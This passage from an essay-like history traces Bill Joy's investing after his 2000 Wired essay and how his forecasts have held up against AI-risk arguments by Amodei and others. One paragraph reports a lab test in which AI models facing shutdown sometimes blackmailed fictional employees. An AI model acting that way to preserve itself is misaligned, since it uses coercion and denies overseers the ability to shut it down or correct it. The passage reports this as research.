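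Kleiner never raised a second pandemic fund. Seidenberg told Primack that returns would be "fine" and that the firm had stopped raising small specialised funds. She also said that a company that works only on pandemics is a poor investment, because it depends on a pandemic happening and then on governments choosing to buy its product. Kleiner therefore backed only companies whose work would also sell in normal times. Her account supports Joy's complaint to Reiss that markets ignore catastrophes. By 2020 all of Kleiner's healthcare partners had left, although Byers remained an adviser.

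### Beliefs, method or subject

Whether Joy had retreated depends on what he had changed: his beliefs about the dangers, his way of dealing with them, or the subject he worked on.

Joy denied changing his beliefs. "I stand by everything I wrote," he told Reiss in 2003, and in 2005 he told InternetNews that "all the things I wrote about are true". At TED he spoke enthusiastically about his firm's investments in education, the environment and pandemic defence, but said they would not solve the larger problem he had written about in Wired, because "you can't solve a problem with the management of technology with more technology". He still wanted to limit access to dangerous information, though he expected scientists to find this hard to accept.

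But by 2006 Joy no longer expected human extinction this century, and he saw more value in the defences he had dismissed in the essay. He still believed that attackers had the advantage, but he now wanted "sensible defense" as well as restrictions, because no restriction would stop every crazy person. This brought him closer to Kurzweil and More, who had wanted to speed up defensive technology all along.

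A change of method explains the pandemic fund well, since Joy was using money instead of essays to work on the danger that had worried him most. But it does not explain why he stopped campaigning. He told the TED audience that he didn't really talk about the subject any more because enough frustrating and depressing things were going on. Yet in the same talk he called for better policy, which a campaign might have achieved. By his own account, he had given up the approach he thought necessary for one he thought insufficient. That is the best evidence for calling the move a retreat, and his reasons (unsatisfactory prescriptions, a hostile administration and weariness) suggest discouragement more than a change of mind.

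Clean tech was a change of subject for Joy. From about 2006 he spent most of his working time on technologies such as better batteries, which do nothing to stop an engineered disease or an intelligent machine. He had, however, cared about the environment before he joined Kleiner, and in 2003 he spoke to Reiss about limiting greed to avoid an environmental disaster. He also told the TED audience that his new interests related to the problems in the essay, because a growing urban population would put great pressure on the world.

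Some of his investments are hard to reconcile with the essay. At TED he said that companies he had invested in made him confident that chips would improve another hundredfold, and he looked forward to $10 computers that could educate the world's poor. He did not mention that, by the essay's reasoning, the same chips would bring intelligent robots closer. He was also excited about carbon nanotubes, a product of nanotechnology, but these are easier to defend because they do not copy themselves and a narrow form of relinquishment would have allowed them.

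### The map of grand challenges

Joy soon influenced which green companies Kleiner looked for. At a company retreat in late 2006, he showed his partners what they came to call the "map of grand challenges", according to a New York Times Magazine article quoted in powerpal's *Kleiner Perkins and Energy Investing* (2008). Grist's *Valley forging* describes it as a matrix of coloured squares. Joy and his colleagues listed the breakthroughs they wanted, such as a cheaper and safer battery, then looked for scientists and engineers who could deliver them, whereas venture capitalists mostly choose among the plans that founders bring them.

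Scientific American's *Go for Broke* reported that Joy explained the method at a conference in October 2011, using desalination as his example. Desalinated water cost about $1 per cubic metre, and he asked what it would take to make it for 10 cents. He imagined a box that takes in seawater and puts out clean water and dry salt, since leftover brine is a hazard. Joy thought an idea was not ready for investment until someone could answer questions such as how much energy the box needs, whether that energy should arrive as heat or electricity, and what salt water will do to the box over the years.

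Joy had no interest in "me-too" investments such as solar companies slightly ahead of their rivals. He preferred to take a bigger risk on something that could matter more, and to stop if it failed. He thought projects with a 90 percent chance of failure were the government's job, and that green products would eventually have to survive without subsidies.

The method can identify a valuable breakthrough, but it cannot make that breakthrough possible. By April 2011 Joy had told a Fortune conference that the search for cheap desalination had failed. Woolley (2011) reported in *Bill Joy* that every process found in the search needed heat, and that hot salt water corrodes almost anything. Joy had turned to cleaning used water instead.

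At TED he had compared new materials to Moore's law and said they would drive progress on the environment. The comparison was too hopeful. Chip companies had improved the same basic device on a fairly predictable schedule for forty years. A new material may never work outside the laboratory, and if it does, someone still has to build factories for it.

### What the green investments returned

Kleiner doubled its initial $100 million commitment to green technology and added a $500 million Green Growth Fund in 2008. Marinova (2019), in *How the Kleiner Perkins Empire Fell*, counted $630 million invested in 54 clean-tech companies between 2004 and 2009. Twelve of the firm's 22 partners spent at least some of their time on those companies. Joy made more than 20 early-stage investments, according to RMI's *Bill Joy*, and by 2011 he was spending much of his time overseeing the firm's portfolio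 of nearly 60 green start-ups.

The results were poor for years. Reuters' *How cleantech tarnished Kleiner and VC star John Doerr* found in early 2013 that Kleiner had sold only one of the 38 green companies listed on its website. Investors had once valued that company, the solar-panel maker Miasole, at $1 billion, but a Chinese company bought it for $30 million. Before the sale, Doerr had reportedly lent Miasole about $2.5 million of his own money to pay its staff. Three others had gone public, but their shares were trading far below the offering price. The electric-car maker Fisker later went bankrupt. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, did not go public until 16 years after Kleiner first invested.

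Some of the causes were beyond Kleiner's control. The financial crisis cut off money for solar and wind projects, Chinese manufacturers undercut American ones, and fracking made natural gas cheap. Congress also failed to pass a limit on carbon emissions. But in *Kleiner trial suggests that cleantech wasn't the real problem*, Fehrenbacher (2015) thought the firm's own management might be more to blame. She was writing about the trial of former partner Ellen Pao's discrimination suit, where witnesses described harassment and serious conflict among the people running the green investments.

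Bad management may well have made things worse, but clean-tech investors lost money across Silicon Valley. Kleiner's early successes had little to do with the new materials Joy favoured. Opower sold software that helped utilities reduce their customers' energy use. Nest, which Google bought for $3.2 billion, made a thermostat.

Joy's own results are hard to separate from the rest of the firm's. Kleiner did not publish its funds' returns, and SunVolta and Solasta, the companies Primack linked to him in *Big changes coming to Kleiner Perkins* (2012), never became well known. Primack also reported that Joy would not be a general partner in the firm's next fund. At the Pao trial, Doerr explained that Kleiner had been shrinking and wanted to make room for younger partners, but he did not mention Joy's investment record. Joy left in 2014, and in 2017 Kleiner began turning its green investment arm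 into a separate firm (Griffith, 2017, *Kleiner Perkins Spins Out Green Growth Fund*).

Kleiner's clean-tech portfolio looked better later. Doerr said in 2021 that the firm had put $1 billion into a hundred clean-tech companies, that most had failed, and that the investment was by then worth $3 billion (tim.blog, 2021). He was promoting a book on climate change at the time, and his figure was a current valuation, not cash returned to investors. If the average dollar was invested around 2009, tripling it by 2021 is a return of just under 10 percent a year. That is decent, but a Kleiner fund from the mid-1990s had paid back $32 for every dollar. Kleiner also missed the early rounds of Facebook and Twitter while it concentrated on clean tech.

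### Ionic Materials

Joy kept investing his own money in clean tech after leaving Kleiner. He led financings for Solidia Technologies, which makes cement with lower emissions, and for Ionic Materials, a battery company in Massachusetts. The Ionic investment followed his method almost exactly. A better battery was on the list of grand challenges, and his search for one led him to Michael Zimmerman, an engineering professor at Tufts University who had founded the company.

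When a battery charges or discharges, ions move between its two electrodes through a material called the electrolyte. In an ordinary lithium-ion battery, this is a flammable liquid. Zimmerman had developed a solid plastic that conducts ions at room temperature, and the company showed a prototype that kept working after being shot several times. The plastic might also make cheaper electrodes practical. Alkaline batteries use zinc and manganese dioxide, which are more abundant than lithium, but with a liquid electrolyte they fail after a few dozen recharges. Ionic expected them to last for thousands of recharges with its plastic.

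DW quoted Joy as telling Wired in 2017, "I think this is a black swan," meaning a rare breakthrough. Ionic had about 25 employees. It hoped to start early manufacturing in two or three years and to cut the cost to $30 per kilowatt-hour within five.

Joy was betting on Ionic's plan to use a new material to cut battery costs to $30 per kilowatt-hour in five years. In 2017, a new Korean factory could make lithium-ion battery packs for $162 per kilowatt-hour, and the cost had been falling by 19 percent with each doubling of the industry's cumulative production. At that rate, reaching $30 would take eight doublings, or 256 times as much cumulative production. Meanwhile, competitors' costs would keep falling as they made more of their existing batteries.

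Investors including Renault, Nissan and Mitsubishi put $65 million into Ionic in 2018. The following year, Ionic announced a battery with the manufacturer A123, which i3connect's *Ionic Materials* lists as a partner. The battery combined Ionic's plastic with fairly conventional lithium-ion electrodes, a more modest plan than replacing lithium with zinc.

Under the 2017 timetable, Ionic was to start manufacturing by 2020. It closed in June 2024. Former employees told Steve LeVine, for The Information's *Next-Gen Battery Developer Ionic Materials Closes Down*, that the company had dismissed more than 40 people, almost its entire workforce, and was preparing to sell its equipment. Less than three months later, the Swedish battery maker Northvolt shut down Cuberg, another American start-up working on lithium-metal batteries. In *The Death of Cuberg Reflects a Battery Industry Shakeout*, LeVine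 recalled that only a few years earlier almost any company in the field had seemed able to attract venture capital.

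## Later judgements of the essay and its forecasts

In April 2024, two months before Ionic closed, Joy's Wired essay was circulating on social media again. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had posted about it on X. The writer James Pethokoukis argued in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that the publication of Joy's essay had marked the end of a period of American optimism about technology. Others had been reassessing the essay since 2008, and they disagreed about whether it was a mistake and, if so, what kind.

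### Premature, neglected or harmful

Lucas Graves reviewed the essay in *Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer*, written for Wired's fifteenth-anniversary issue in 2008. He reported that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had not advanced far enough to make Joy's scenarios possible. That was correct, but eight years was too soon to judge much, because only one of Joy's dated forecasts, about molecular electronics, was due by 2010. The phrase "a while longer" also allows for the possibility that Joy was right about the danger but wrong about the timing.

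In 2015 a columnist complained in Common Dreams' *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us--Revisited* that nobody had acted on Joy's warnings. The columnist cited a recent open letter in which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many specialists asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. The signatories warned that such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials". Joy had drawn almost exactly the same contrast between nuclear weapons and genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The columnist thought Congress had blinded itself in the 1990s by closing its Office of Technology Assessment, which had cost $22 million a year, and wanted Congress to reopen it.

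An advisory office falls far short of relinquishment. The essay was also famous from the start, so it was neglected only in that governments did not do what Joy wanted. The columnist quoted a likely reason for their inaction from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Russell knew of no large movement to regulate the field, "because we don't know how to write such regulation". Joy had run into the same problem with his second manuscript.

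Pethokoukis thought people had taken Joy far too seriously. He divides recent American history into "Up Wing" periods, when people were enthusiastic about growth and technology, and "Down Wing" periods, when they worried about the risks. He ends the last Up Wing period in 2000, although by his own account the productivity boom continued into the mid-2000s, and he suggests the essay as the symbolic turning point. It makes a good symbol because it appeared in the techno-optimists' leading magazine within weeks of the Nasdaq's peak. But the gloom had many other possible causes, including September 11, the Iraq war and the financial crisis, all of which Pethokoukis mentions.

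Pethokoukis also thought fears like Joy's were possibly the reason that the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the American government started in 2000, never pursued the molecular manufacturing Drexler had described. He quoted Eli Dourado's estimate that if nanotechnology had only a one percent chance of doubling the world economy, getting it a year sooner would be worth about a trillion dollars. That is one percent of a year's world output, and it leaves out any chance of the disasters Joy was writing about. The programme's managers also had a scientific reason to avoid assemblers, because Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was arguing publicly that they could not work.

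If Pethokoukis is right, though, Joy got a small part of what he had asked for, because the United States gave up a line of research partly out of fear. The government did this without a treaty or inspectors, by declining to fund the work. That would have been unusually easy, since hardly any company was ready to build assemblers with its own money. AI companies do not depend on government grants in the same way.

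Since 2023, people have tended to bring up the essay in arguments about AI. In *Angel vs. Demon*, Duke (2023) connected it with a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Fortune (2023), however, Vinod Khosla, who had founded Sun with Joy, regarded AI "doomers" as conspiracy theorists in tinfoil hats.

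### Joy's dates against the record

Joy gave dates for four developments, with varying confidence.

| Forecast | Joy's confidence | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, built in quantity, a million times as powerful as a personal computer of 2000 | Likely | 2030 | Near schedule for some kinds of computing |
| An intelligent robot | Possible | 2030 | Intelligence close, robots well behind |
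| Molecular electronics mature and enormously lucrative | Should happen | About 2010 | Failed |
| The breakthrough that would lead to assemblers | Quite likely | About 2020 | Failed |

Joy's forecast of a millionfold increase in computing power over 30 years required about 20 doublings, or one every 18 months. Intel's 1 GHz Pentium III, which came out a month before the essay, could do at most about 4 billion calculations a second. The RTX 5090, a graphics card that Nvidia began selling for home computers in January 2025, can do about 105 trillion, or 26,000 times as many. Joy's schedule required an increase of roughly 90,000 times by then, so the card was a little under three years behind. It is several times faster at the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use, and by that measure it was on schedule.

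This comparison favors Joy, because the card costs more than many complete computers and helps only with work that programmers can split into thousands of parts and run at the same time. Programs that must run one step at a time have sped up far less since 2000.

Joy was also wrong about how computers would become more powerful. Chipmakers kept shrinking silicon transistors and put thousands of simple processors on one chip, rather than turning to molecular circuits. Molecular electronics never became the lucrative industry he had forecast.

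Assemblers did not arrive either. Pethokoukis observed in 2024 that nanomachines like those Joy imagined were still science fiction, and that real nanotechnology had become a branch of materials science, with products such as waterproof fabrics, scratch-resistant coatings and engine lubricants. Both of Joy's failed forecasts were therefore about nanotechnology, and the physicists who had once persuaded him that it would not work any time soon were right.

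Joy's concern later shifted to biology. In a 2017 interview excerpted on the blog Afflictor, he said that the really dangerous nanotechnology was now genetic, because it is compatible with human biology and can therefore be contagious. The nearest thing to gray goo that scientists now take seriously is also biological. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei discusses "mirror life", organisms whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those in all known life. Existing enzymes might be unable to digest such organisms, so in the worst case they could spread without limit and crowd out all other life. This resembles Drexler's picture of artificial bacteria that outcompete real ones. In 2024 a group of scientists concluded that mirror bacteria might be feasible within one to a few decades, though both their feasibility and their effects are very uncertain.

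Joy's forecast about robots has a little over three years left. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so human-level machine intelligence by 2030 does not seem far-fetched. But Joy also thought it would be only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. Anyone with the file can copy an AI model in minutes, but running the copy takes chips, electricity and buildings that people still supply, and no robot can build another from raw materials.

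Critics such as Dertouzos had correctly pointed out that Joy's forecast did not explain how anyone would write the software. Developers later solved this problem by training programs on enormous amounts of data instead of writing out what the programs should do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the method as so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computation. Computing power thus mattered about as much as Joy had thought, but for a reason he did not give. AI companies also did not have to wait for a personal computer a million times as fast, because they could link thousands of chips in a data centre.

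Joy's second argument came from his own career. After decades of trying to make software reliable, he suspected that people overestimate their ability to design things. Amodei supplies some evidence for this. When researchers told Anthropic's model Claude in a laboratory test that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch, and other companies' models often did the same. The systems Amodei describes are arguably worse than the fragile code Joy had in mind, because a programmer can at least read such code, whereas people grow these systems instead of building them and only partly understand how they work.

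### From knowledge to know-how

Amodei read Joy's essay when it came out and writes that it had "a profound impact" on him. He took the title of his chapter on misuse, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy's sentence about extreme individuals. He considers the essay too pessimistic but calls the issues in it "surprisingly prescient", judging Joy by what individuals might do with biology. In 2024, Pethokoukis had said the essay was not prescient, based largely on the nanomachines, and that gene editing looked more promising than scary.

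Amodei adds a step missing from Joy's account of knowledge-enabled mass destruction. Killing on a huge scale requires both motive and ability, and the two rarely go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may have the motive but lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will give such a person the ability without the training by guiding them through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. Joy had remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. On Amodei's account, a good enough AI tutor could let a mathematician do the work of a biologist.

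Joy had written that "knowledge alone" would enable people to use the new technologies. For 25 years this was too simple, because pathogen genomes were freely available but much of the practical know-how was not published. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had a member with university training in virology, and he still failed to produce anthrax and Ebola. The essay treats intelligent machines and engineered diseases as separate dangers, and Joy did not foresee that the machines might supply the know-how needed to make the diseases.

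The evidence that AI already does this is suggestive but thin. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 indicated that language models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. A very small chance is still small after tripling, and the company was estimating an outcome it could not safely test from start to finish. In January 2026, Amodei thought that models without safeguards were close to being able to guide someone with a degree in a science other than biology through the whole process.

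Other barriers are low. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom DNA filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Joy and Kurzweil had wanted to keep that virus's genome off the internet in 2005. When Amodei wrote, American law still did not require suppliers to check their orders.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his fears, though he has rarely heard it, is that many people could soon be able to carry out a biological attack without anyone wanting to. Attackers might be put off because they could catch the disease, could not easily choose their victims, and would have to keep working for months. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he calls this lack of motive "very flimsy protection". Joy told Reiss something similar about computer viruses in 2003.

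He also agrees with Joy that defence is harder than attack in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while governments have to organise vaccines and treatment for millions of people. Unlike Joy, he does not extend this to everything, and he has some hope that defenders can keep up with AI-led cyberattacks. He worries less about lone killers than about governments or companies using AI to seize power, which Joy's essay touches on only in the passage from Kaczynski about a tiny elite.

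Joy is no longer the only famous computer entrepreneur to warn about the dangers of new technology. Tech Brew reported in August 2026 that Bill Gates, who had given a series of interviews about AI, job losses and bioterrorism, thought he might now be the "shrillest voice" on the subject. Gates said that technology executives were very worried in private but played down the risks in public. Joy had complained in 2000 that there was no profit in publicising the dangers.

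### Pauses and filters

Few people who worried about AI took up the idea of relinquishment at first. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* notes that people in the AI risk community almost never demanded immediate, strict regulation before 2022, but that such talk then became commonplace.

In March 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark organised an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. This request was much more precise than anything in Joy's essay, because it specified who should stop, what they should stop and for how long. The signatories did not ask for a pause in any other research, including other research on AI. More than 30,000 people signed, but no pause followed. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected one, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

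Bill McKibben, who had written *Enough* (2003), a book about AI, robotics and human genetic engineering, came nearer to Joy's position. His *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* supported the letter as a step towards shutting the technology down. He pointed out that humans can decide not to build something they are capable of building, and that they had so far restrained nuclear and biological weapons. In reply to Kurzweil's point about lost cures, he accepted that some people would die waiting for drugs if ordinary science took a generation or two longer to work out the structure of proteins, but he thought avoiding extinction justified this. His argument holds if waiting lowers the risk by a useful amount, but a delay that only postponed the same danger would bring much less benefit for the same loss of life.

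*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes a further problem with a temporary pause. Chips keep improving while training stops, so developers can make a sudden leap when they resume. At Joy's rate of one doubling every 18 months, they would have about 26 percent more computing power after a six-month pause and about a thousand times more after a 15-year pause. Preventing this leap would mean restricting chips as well, which Joy, a chip designer by profession, never clearly proposed.

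Amodei wrote in January 2026 that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build it, others soon would, and that authoritarian states would continue even if democracies stopped. He wanted to deny those states advanced chips and use the few years gained to develop AI more carefully.

Under that plan, nobody gives up any knowledge. Chip controls limit who can train the largest models, but companies in the democracies still build them. Amodei expects the democracies' advantage to last only until the authoritarian states can make their own chips.

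Filters on AI models are closer to what Joy was proposing by the mid-2000s. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has used a separate program to detect and block answers that would help someone make biological weapons, which adds close to 5 percent to the cost of running some models. Amodei would also require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and he thinks even rival states might agree on restraint over biological weapons, because dictators do not want bioterrorism either. As with Joy's science guilds, experts would keep the dangerous knowledge and other people would find it harder to get. Amodei acknowledges that a company can save money by dropping its filters, so he expects that governments may have to require them. Even then, a filter on a company's own servers would not cover models that people have already downloaded.

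### Joy's silence

Joy has made no known public statement about AI since 2023, and it is unclear whether he signed the pause letter. His latest known comment is from the 2017 interview, in which he said that there were "clearly ethical risks and danger in AI" but that he was at a distance from it, did not know how to slow it down, and was better at inventing things than at lobbying.
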